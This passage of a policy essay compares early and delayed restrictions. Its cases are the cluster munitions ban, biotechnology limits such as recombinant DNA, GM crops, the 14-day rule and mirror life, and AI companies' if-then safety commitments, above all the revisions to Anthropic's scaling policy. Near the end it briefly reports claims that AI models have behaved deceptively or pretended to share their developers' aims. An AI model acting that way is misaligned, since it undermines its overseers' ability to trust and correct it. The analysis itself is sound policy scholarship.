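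Cluster munitions caused 1,063 recorded casualties in 2025, nearly 240 percent more than in 2024, according to MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions*. Many more casualties go unreported. New attacks in Ukraine and Myanmar, neither of which has joined the treaty, caused 946 of the recorded casualties, and old duds caused the other 117. A year before MAG's report, Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025) had reported that yearly casualties were down substantially since 2008. The count now depends mostly on whether countries outside the treaty are at war.

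#### Arsenals outside the treaty

The 18 producers include the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Iran, Pakistan and both Koreas. The *Monitor* found evidence of new production in nine of the 18 during the latest reporting period. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

The United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023 and had made at least seven transfers by October 2024, according to Particle.news' *New Monitor Report Finds Over 1,200 Civilian Casualties From Cluster Munitions*. American law forbids the transfer of cluster munitions that fail more than 1 percent of the time, as Welch (2026) told the Senate in *Statement on Cluster Munitions*. The Pentagon put the failure rate of the shells it sent at up to 2.35 percent, and President Biden overrode the limit. Ukraine had a serious case for wanting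 them because Russia was already firing cluster munitions at it, ordinary shells were running short, and the duds would fall on Ukraine's own land.

In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to move nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine. One of the companies involved is Bulgarian, although Bulgaria is a member of the convention.

Campaigners hope that stigma will restrain countries that never joined the convention. Israel's record is mixed evidence for this. The Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) records that Israel has protested against the alleged use of cluster munitions on its territory. In 2020 Israel announced that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them, but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to produce them for the United States. That December the United States voted for the first time against the yearly UN resolution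 supporting the convention. Russia cast the only other vote against, and 138 states voted in favour.

### Would an earlier ban have been better?

Someone who favours waiting can cite this as a success. The evidence from Lebanon countered the best argument for keeping modern types, so negotiators could ban almost all of them and require members to destroy their stocks. A protocol agreed in 1980 would probably have resembled the one on napalm, placing some limits on use near towns but leaving every arsenal intact.

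But a weak early rule need not have ruled out a strong later one. The 1980 convention also restricted landmines. When states tightened those rules only slightly in 1996, disappointed governments and campaigners negotiated outside the convention and secured a full ban within two years. Rosert's dissertation suggests the opposite, so it is hard to say whether an early protocol on cluster munitions would have helped or delayed the full ban.

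An early rule might also have included the great powers. The United States accepted the napalm protocol in the last days of the 1980 conference, and the Soviet Union followed. By 2008, after decades of building cluster munitions and planning around them, neither the United States nor Russia would sign the treaty banning them. A modest rule would protect more Ukrainians today than a total ban Russia never joined, but only if Russia obeyed it. That is doubtful, since the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks and Russia has carried them out anyway.

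The strongest argument against the delay is therefore the harm done by duds, the submunitions that fail to explode on impact. Every war fought with cluster munitions between 1980 and 2008 left more duds in the ground, and nobody needed the evidence from all those wars to know that duds kill. The argument is weaker for stockpiles, because the largest military powers might have kept theirs even if the ban had come earlier.

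### Lithuania leaves

On 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to withdraw from the convention, according to the Cluster Munition Monitor (2025). The Lithuanian government wanted every available means of defence against Russia. Members of a ban also have the option to leave, which becomes more valuable when they feel threatened.

The withdrawal terms encourage countries to leave early. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but a country at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. This prevents members from dropping the ban in the middle of a war, when the weapon is most tempting. But a country that fears an invasion and wants to keep its choice of weapons open, as Lithuania did, has to leave while it is still at peace, before it knows whether an invasion will come.

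A member that leaves the treaty does not get back the stocks it destroyed. It would have to buy or build new ones, but with 18 potential producers outside the treaty, a country with money and friendly suppliers could probably rearm. The ban is therefore easier to reverse than the destruction of 1.49 million munitions suggests.

No other member has followed Lithuania out of the convention so far. Vanuatu joined in September 2025, and the remaining members have a new five-year plan for the convention, according to CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026). In July 2026 Lithuania's parliamentary parties also agreed on a plan to lift the country's constitutional ban on nuclear weapons, according to CNA's *Lithuania moves to end nuclear weapon ban as 'situation getting worse'* (2026). One exit is weak evidence against the idea that an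 early ban must last forever. It also gives advocates of bans a reason to worry that members may leave when they no longer feel safe.

### What carries over to AI-enabled weapons

Political scientists have compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the earlier ones against blinding lasers and landmines. They found that organising methods such as building coalitions, briefing diplomats and bringing in experts transfer well to the new campaign, but the message transfers much less well.

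Landmine campaigners had photographs of people who had lost legs, and campaigners against lasers could describe blindness. But an autonomous drone leaves the same wounds as one with a human operator, so it is risky to wait for the kind of evidence that settled the argument over cluster munitions. Researchers in Lebanon could count the duds in a field. If a drone's software picks the wrong target, the only proof may be a log that the army keeps secret.

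Better technology may also weaken the argument that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers, whereas better submunitions did not save the case for cluster munitions. This difference is a reason to rely more on the objection that a machine violates human dignity by deciding to kill, however accurate it is. Waiting would do little to strengthen or refute that objection because it doesn't depend on future evidence, but governments that don't share its moral premise will be harder to persuade.

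Inspectors can count cluster munitions and engineers can destroy them, but autonomy is a function that many weapons can have. The comparison therefore suggests a duty to keep attacks under human control rather than a ban on a class of weapons. States could borrow from the 2008 negotiations by making the duty general and requiring any government that wants an exception to justify it.

The remaining choice is where to negotiate. In 2020 only 30 states backed a ban on autonomous weapons and no government had taken the role that Norway played in Oslo, so the comparison advised staying in the consensus forum for the time being and pressing for majority votes there. The number of supporting states is a smaller obstacle now that most states have voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, and Norway's process began with only about 25 states behind a call for a ban. But a treaty without the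 main military powers would protect people mainly from attacks by its own members. In 2025, every recorded casualty of a cluster munition attack was in a country that had not joined the ban.

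## Biotechnology: early limits that were loosened, kept or extended

The argument for waiting depends on the assumption that an early rule is hard to undo. Biotechnology is a better test of that assumption than weapons treaties, because governments rarely learn that a weapon they banned was harmless. Scientists and governments have restricted several biological techniques before anyone knew how dangerous they were, and the oldest of these limits is about fifty years old.

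### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment after a colleague telephoned to object. By 1973 scientists could cut DNA at chosen points, join it to other DNA and insert the result into *E. coli*, which then copied it.

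In July 1974 a committee chaired by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and records that everyone observed it.

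About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), they knew too little to rank the dangers and had stopped the experiments that would have let them do so. This matches the case in Gans's model where only use reveals the harm. The scientists chose something like a limited rollout. Most experiments could go ahead behind physical barriers and in weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, with stricter precautions where they guessed the risk was higher. Only four or five people voted against the final statement.

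The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only NIH-funded scientists, but other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies chose to comply.

#### Thirty months without a change

Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the rules clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to become an epidemic germ. At Asilomar, a British specialist had asked the members of one panel who among them had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. As with the Audio Home Recording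 Act, some of the information the drafters lacked already existed.

Even so, the guidelines stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. NIH had promised frequent revisions but set out no procedure for making them, partly because it feared that a formal one would be too rigid. Without a procedure, opponents could attack every change on procedural grounds. They argued that NIH had broken environmental law, and in May 1977 they filed two lawsuits, one to stop all recombinant DNA research and the other to block a study designed to measure the risk. Blocking the study would have prevented the government from learning whether its rules were necessary.

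The revised guidelines of January 1979 finally included a procedure for changing them. NIH would publish any proposed change at least 30 days before its advisory committee met, the committee would debate it in public, and the director would decide. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson 1982), lists what happened next.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Many experiments exempt, weaker containment for others |
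| January 1980 | Weaker containment for some work with K-12, and less reporting to NIH |
| November 1980 | Weaker containment again |
| July 1981 | Research with K-12 exempt |
| April 1982 | Rules still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, with prior review of certain experiments |

Seven years after Berg's committee called for a halt, NIH had freed research using the K-12 strain of E. coli from its restrictions. This was most of the field, since about 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies used K-12. NIH first revised its guidelines after thirty months, then revised them four more times over about the next forty months.

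The relaxation of the recombinant DNA guidelines is good evidence that early guidelines can be undone, but it doesn't show that early laws can be. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to regulate the research, including one for a total moratorium until someone had assessed the risk. Two got through committee, but none reached a floor vote in either chamber. If one had passed, every later relaxation might have needed another act of Congress.

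The guidelines may also have helped to defeat those bills. Many scientists saw self-regulation as a way to prevent legislation, and they lobbied hard against the bills. Someone who believed in 1977 that the research was dangerous could fairly have complained that a mild early rule was reducing *q*, the chance of getting a strict one later. That complaint is no longer persuasive, because none of the disasters discussed at Asilomar happened. But Fredrickson insists that this is hindsight and should not be used to judge the decision.

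#### The rules that companies wanted

Local rules multiplied around Boston even as the federal rules loosened. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, stopped all recombinant DNA work for three months and asked a board of residents to study it. The ordinance that followed was stricter than the NIH guidelines. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that it forbade experiments NIH allowed. Walter Gilbert of Harvard took some of his experiments to a biological warfare laboratory in England.

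*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that ninety communities in the Boston area had passed such rules by 2024. Companies were a large part of the reason. When Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge because the political battle there was over. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, and met 200 worried residents and a board that seemed ready to ban the technique. Biogen also helped revive the Cambridge rules, which a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed.

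Biogen accepted inspections and fees but opposed a proposal to review its permit every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a plant that the city might then close. The council settled for a yearly inspection. Frequent reviews make a rule easier to correct, but they also create the kind of uncertainty for anyone building under it that made Pindyck's firm delay investing.

The Cambridge rules persisted, much as Coate and Morris would predict, because firms that had adapted to them came to defend them. The region now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world, so the rules do not seem to have done much damage. Scheffler argues that they even helped, by making investment safer. That is plausible, but Biogen's papers show that it mainly wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, which would have attracted companies without the rules.

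#### Berg's lesson, and the critics of Asilomar

Berg argued in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists at publicly funded institutions should agree on regulation with the public as early as possible, because it will be too late once company scientists dominate a field.

The history supports part of this. NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, but this had no effect on companies that received none. Commercial work soon made up 95 percent or more of all use of recombinant DNA, so a rule that relied on research funding would have missed nearly all of it. But Scheffler's history also shows that cities could still regulate the companies, because they needed building permits and sewers. Some Californian firms avoided this by choosing more lenient towns, so this power works best where a company has a strong reason to stay. For AI, Berg's deadline passed years ago, since companies already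 dominate the most advanced research. Governments that want to restrict AI have to rely on something other than research grants.

*CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay by Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha in Issues in Science and Technology, disputes Berg's recollection of Asilomar as a success. The organisers chose the participants, nearly all of them molecular biologists, and left ethics and biological weapons off the agenda. The meeting never formally discussed an open letter from the group Science for the People that demanded public participation. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy "in private".

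The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in three and a half days, but it also left gaps. Cobb (2025) notes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained that threat, was absent. In 1982 the NIH committee decided against a rule on such weapons because a 1972 treaty already prohibited them. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty but was secretly working on genetically engineered weapons.

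The scientists at Asilomar also set aside the deliberate release of modified organisms because they felt unable to assess it. The 1976 guidelines prohibited release for the time being. Jasanoff and her co-authors see the later fight over modified crops as the public reopening the questions that Asilomar had excluded.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops in October 1998, though no law required it. Approval needed the votes of enough member states, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new crops until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing them. The EU adopted those rules in 2003 and approved a modified sweetcorn for import in May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that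 the halt had caused undue delay.

The halt lasted less than six years and ended roughly when the governments that supported it got what they had asked for. But European farmers still grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved before the halt. Since 2015, EU governments have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory for reasons other than safety, and more than half quickly did.

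The underlying law was even slower to change. The EU adopted it in 2001, before scientists had tools that could alter a plant's own genes at a chosen point. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the law covered plants made with such tools as well. The European Commission sets out the steps that followed:

- In November 2019 member states asked for a study, which the Commission published in April 2021.
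- In July 2023 the Commission proposed a new law.
- On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted it.
- On 17 July 2028 it will begin to apply, ten years after the ruling.

According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the new law regulates a plant based on its final genetic make-up instead of how breeders produced it. It covers edits to a plant's own genes and the insertion of genes from plants that could breed with it. If officials verify that the changes are simple enough, the plant counts as conventional. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment, authorisation and a label. Crops with genes from unrelated species, the main subject of the 1998 dispute, stay under the old law.

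Europe's limits on modified crops are the strongest example of early limits that stick. A temporary halt was followed by a demanding law, and Europe took almost three decades to relax part of it. Much of the loss is permanent. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States and stopped developing modified crops meant only for the European market. A European farmer can buy new seed the season after an approval, but a research programme that has left may not come back. The recoverable share φ is therefore much higher for farmers than for European science.

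Still, the case differs in two ways from the one Rinehart and Thierer worry about. The halt was not especially early, since American farmers had grown modified crops commercially since 1996. Inertia also explains only part of the delay, because many Europeans did not want the crops. Activists destroyed research plots, shoppers boycotted the products, and governments responded to their voters. When a rule survives because people still support it, that doesn't show the legislature has failed to learn.

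More evidence of safety did little to end the dispute, because safety was only part of it. American officials treated decades of use in food and animal feed as proof of safety. European critics also objected to patents on seeds, the power of a few companies and the effect on small farms, which feeding trials could not address. The European Commission's *Council Adopts Regulation on New Genomic Techniques* (2026) describes years of similar argument over patents and sustainability before the new law passed.

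Europe's procedures also favoured the restriction. A crop could not be sold while its application was undecided, so governments that wanted to restrict it only had to prevent a decision. In the United States, one official could relax the NIH guidelines after taking advice.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Around 1979, soon after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation, an American ethics board proposed that no laboratory should grow a human embryo for more than 14 days. At about that point an embryo begins to form the primitive streak, the first sign of a body plan. It can also no longer split into twins, so some people regard this as the start of an individual. The advocacy group Nebraska Cures points out that no laboratory could then keep an embryo alive for nearly that long. Britain made the limit law in 1990, and other countries adopted it in laws or guidelines.

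The limit therefore restrained almost nobody for 37 years. In 2016, two teams grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Scientists began to argue that longer experiments could explain miscarriages and birth defects. In May 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, dropped the limit. Scientific American's *Limit on Lab-Grown Human Embryos Dropped by Stem Cell Body* reports that the society advised case-by-case review of longer experiments rather than setting a longer limit.

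Live Science's *Influential panel recommends removing '14-day rule' on lab-grown embryos* quotes the biologist Kathy Niakan, a member of the task force, who warned that going past 14 days would be irresponsible and, in many places, illegal. The society could easily lift the limit in its own guidelines, but it could not change the law, where the limit has been hard to lift. In Britain, for example, only Parliament can do that.

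The 14-day limit held back almost no research while the science was young, and it gave the public a clear promise that helped embryo research win acceptance. Supporters of early restriction often admire it for these reasons, but it is an awkward example for the option value argument, which depends on new information arriving. The objection to research on older embryos was moral, and nothing scientists discovered by 2021 showed it to be mistaken. But scientists had become able to exceed the limit, so keeping it now meant giving up a field of research.

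The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, observes that the task force that helped decide on the change included some of the researchers behind the 2016 breakthrough. They understood the science better than almost anyone else, but the limit had constrained their work and they stood to gain from its removal. A commentary from the Royal Society of Canada objects that the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed the limit before asking the public, who might have preferred to keep or even shorten it. It also warns that countries without laws could become havens for the research.

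### Mirror life

The most recent attempt at an early limit concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed units and their DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Evolution can't produce one because it would have to reverse everything at once, but a laboratory might eventually build one.

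In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Some of them had hoped to create such bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted the danger. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so the scientists reason that they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might not be able to digest it. It might therefore spread through soil and water and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists admit that this is uncertain, but they could not rule out the worst case.

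They put the capability at least ten years away. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps prove hard. The proposal has several parts:

- Governments should not permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and funders should refuse to pay for it.
- Nobody should make a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell.
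- Authorities should consider monitoring sales of the chemical building blocks.
- Work on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs, should continue without new limits, as should most research on synthetic cells.
- Governments should review these measures regularly as science advances.

The case for restricting mirror bacteria early is unusually strong. Once one laboratory had made a mirror bacterium that could survive only indoors, others could copy the method and leave out the safeguards, so the chance of acting later would fall suddenly. An early restriction would block little useful work, since drug makers can produce mirror molecules in other ways. It would also be easy to lift, because nobody has built a factory for mirror bacteria and a funder could start paying for the research again next year. Like the ban on blinding lasers, the restriction would cover something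 that people can describe precisely and don't much need.

However, if mirror life were harmless, that might be very hard to prove. The ban would hold unless compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous, and the most direct test would be to create some. Researchers can study how immune systems respond to single mirror proteins, but reassuring results would leave doubts about a whole organism. The ban could therefore stay in place for a long time, even if it would be easy to lift.

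The permitted research also keeps making mirror bacteria easier to create. Chemists can already make fairly long pieces of mirror DNA and large mirror proteins. To keep several difficult steps between them and a living mirror cell, regulators may have to extend the limit to work that companies value. A drug company with no interest in mirror bacteria has no reason to oppose today's proposal, but it might well oppose a stricter one. The regular reviews could therefore matter more for tightening the restriction than for loosening it.

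So far the effort relies on persuasion. About 300 people attended a February 2025 meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, and mirror life was among the subjects (Michigan Public, 2025). Scientists planned further meetings in Manchester and Singapore. The 1974 moratorium held because few laboratories could do the experiments and most depended on public money. Mirror life is in a similar position for now because creating it would require large investments and major technical advances. But genetic tools have become much cheaper and more widely available since 1975, and for that reason one of Michigan Public's interviewees found it hard to imagine a second Asilomar.

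### Why some limits were easier to undo

The clearest comparisons are between limits on the same technique. They hold the science constant and vary who could change the rule.

| Limit | Who could loosen it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | The NIH director, on expert advice | Most work exempt by 1981 |
| Cambridge ordinance, 1977 | The city council | Kept, adapted for industry and widely copied |
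| EU law on modified crops, 2001 | Commission, member states and European Parliament | Partly loosened from 2028 |
| 14-day limit in professional guidelines | The stem cell society | Case-by-case review since 2021 |
| 14-day limit in British law | Parliament | Law since 1990 |

Limits were easier to loosen when an expert body could change them by itself, but that isn't the whole explanation. NIH had this power from the start but lacked a settled procedure for revision, and it took thirty months to use the power. None of the limits in the table had a fixed review date, so these cases can't show whether one would have worked better. They do show that a standing procedure can work without a fixed date if somebody wants the change enough to propose it.

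Cheap safety tests also helped, but only where safety was the main concern. Specialists could show fairly quickly that the K-12 strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to cause an epidemic. No comparable test could settle whether a 15-day-old embryo deserves protection or whether a few companies should own Europe's seeds.

Organised opponents of the technology probably made the largest difference in Europe. Recombinant DNA also had determined opponents, who considerably delayed the first revision. Before NIH loosened its rules, the government held a public hearing, considered 170 letters and added 14 members to the advisory committee, six of them from outside biology. Fredrickson believed nobody could then complain that the public had not been consulted. The stem cell society loosened its limit first and called for a public conversation afterwards. This was quicker, but it gave people who had relied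 on the limit good reason to doubt the next one.

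## Promises to restrict AI later, and whether they are kept

Unlike the early limits on biotechnology, which somebody had to be willing to loosen, a promise to restrict AI later depends on somebody being willing to tighten the rules, and whoever does that is usually worse off for it.

Suppose a company has promised to stop training a model if tests show that it is dangerous, and the tests show that it is. If the company stops, it will lose 10 units of value but prevent 40 units of expected harm to the world, 2 of which would have fallen on the company itself. Stopping therefore leaves the company 8 units worse off, so it will keep its promise only if breaking it would lose it at least 8 units in customers, staff and reputation. Suppose it would lose 20 units if outsiders recognised the breach. If the test results are debatable and there is only a 30 percent chance that outsiders will recognise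 it, the expected penalty is 6 units, and the company will continue training.

A company has less reason to keep its promise to stop if a rival keeps going. Customers leave for the rival, so the company loses 15 by stopping now, and it will keep its word only if outsiders have at least a 74 percent chance of recognising a breach. Society also has much less reason to want the promise kept, because the rival builds a similar model anyway and stopping prevents only 5 of harm.

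A company that has promised to restrict its AI later may weaken the promise gradually instead of openly breaking it. It can test a little less often, then redefine a threshold, then narrow a safeguard, with no single change large enough to cause a scandal. Legislators face weaker pressure to abandon such promises, because voters blame them for jobs lost to a restriction but rarely thank them for preventing a disaster.

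### How if-then commitments were meant to work

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explains them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer will delay releasing or even building it until certain safeguards are in place.

In Karnofsky's main example, restrictions apply once a model could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, with perhaps a better than 10 percent chance of success. The person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise. The developer may then release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that help from it, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't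 meet both conditions shouldn't even keep the model.

People who disagree about the future can still support a commitment like this. Those who expect the danger soon also expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it will never come expect little burden beyond the tests. Advocates of waiting should favor such a commitment, because the restriction is not very burdensome unless the danger appears.

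The weak point of these promises is the test for whether a model has reached the trigger for restrictions. The ideal experiment would ask novices to build a real weapon with the model's help, which nobody can responsibly do. Developers mostly rely on quick question-and-answer tests that are easier than the real task. It is reassuring if a model fails them, but a pass doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggested that developers act when a model comes close to the trigger, before it has clearly crossed it.

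Karnofsky also warned that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He hoped that regulators could start turning tested commitments into law in about two years, a period that ended in September 2026. California and New York now require developers to publish their safety frameworks, but neither state requires a company to pause when a model becomes dangerous.

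### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) became the first company to publish a policy of this kind. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to apply the right safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

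Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and also every three months. It would set the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold margin before the dangerous level, and manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It could loosen the restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state were scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The board could also amend the policy, and did so repeatedly.

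| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Regular tests every six months instead of three, and no fixed sixfold margin | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests, and nobody could measure the margin reliably |
| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
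| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little to the risk |
| February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Unclear thresholds, slow governments and competitors that might not stop |

The reasons for the first three changes are plausible, and some of the changes probably improved the testing. But they all gave Anthropic more leeway, and the May 2025 change came in the same month that the company put the security standard into effect.

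The October 2024 version also widened the emergency exception. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could now lower its own safeguards. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

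Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment. The company promises to maintain its existing safeguards, publish regular risk reports, and set public safety goals that are "not hard commitments". Many of the stricter safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could do or greatly speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons or AI itself. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to contain the risk, unless it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.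 But it has not promised to delay if a reckless competitor is close behind, the situation that worries most people.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in an April update that nothing prevents it from pausing anyway. The July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still describes the policy as voluntary.

### The company's reasons

Anthropic (2026) says that its thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

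The company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but it says federal policy moved towards competitiveness and growth instead. Some of the safeguards it might need later are also more than any one company can provide. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security services.

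Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite, gives a more uncomfortable reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down, with serious consequences. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments.

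On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required a detailed argument that the risks were under control, not an automatic pause. The rewrite then removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. This shows the problem with letting a company decide whether its own trigger has been met, though it doesn't prove that the February decision was wrong. Harsher consequences strengthen the promise on paper, but they also give the company a stronger reason to find that the trigger has not been met.

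Karnofsky also admits an error in the original design. He had imagined a single threshold that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to convince governments. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A legislature that waits for compelling evidence could spend years in the same position, with evidence that worries experts but is too weak to win a vote.

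The policy worked better when compliance was easier. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to requests for help with weapons without a policy like this one. That work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal made it harder for them to refuse. By April 2026 the company had also met two of its new public goals, though one was only to launch some research projects. But Karnofsky does not believe that any leading AI company will significantly slow development on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, these promises can raise *q* for safeguards that are easy to adopt, but raise it very little for a halt in development.

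### The critics' reply

Many critics accept that a lone pause might achieve little, but object that other people had relied on the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with openly admitting that it would not keep its old commitments, but argues that it still broke them and made future cooperation harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. When someone complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, replied that they were very clear and pointed to the promise in bold type. Habryka nevertheless thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it.

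Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. That is also a good reason to trust the next promise less.

According to Mowshowitz, many people who worried about AI saw the policy as a compromise in which development could continue as long as the company would stop if it couldn't make its models safe. If so, they tolerated development partly because of the promise. Promising to act later can therefore reduce *q* even if nobody intends to deceive, because people who trust the promise put less effort into getting a law passed.

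Williams and Freund, of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, take a more favourable view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Their first reaction was rather negative. They then compared Anthropic's options, which were to pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, partly because they already thought a pause was unlikely. But they point out that a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report in which the company admits unacceptable risk while justifying a release will attract less attention. They also argue that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if only collective action can solve the problem.

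*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers what triggers for a pause people might have written in 2020, such as AI systems behaving deceptively or pretending to share their developers' aims. It argues that models have now done these things, or nearly done them, and that companies should pause as if they had promised to. This is a useful check on how far people have become used to each small step. It is weaker as a rule for policy, because anyone choosing a trigger in hindsight already knows which ones have been met. Some warning signs from 2020 may also have turned out to be less dangerous than they sounded.

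### When a competitor moves first

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have exceptions that depend on what competitors do. According to the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI's policy in 2024 allowed it to release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and to keep developing only those rated "high" or lower. Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would pause the work or add other protections. It decided case by case which safeguards each threshold required.

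OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall danger. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind says its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Both companies can therefore relax their commitments if competitors lack similar safeguards, though OpenAI's conditions for doing so are stricter.

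These exceptions are reasonable for each company, but they make safeguards across the industry fragile. Suppose each company has a 90 percent chance of keeping its safeguards as long as all the others do, and that one defection releases everyone. The probability that every company keeps its safeguards is then 73 percent with three companies and 28 percent with twelve, which is how many Williams and Freund count as having safety frameworks. This is only an illustration, since the terms of those frameworks differ. A developer that never made a promise could also start the same chain.

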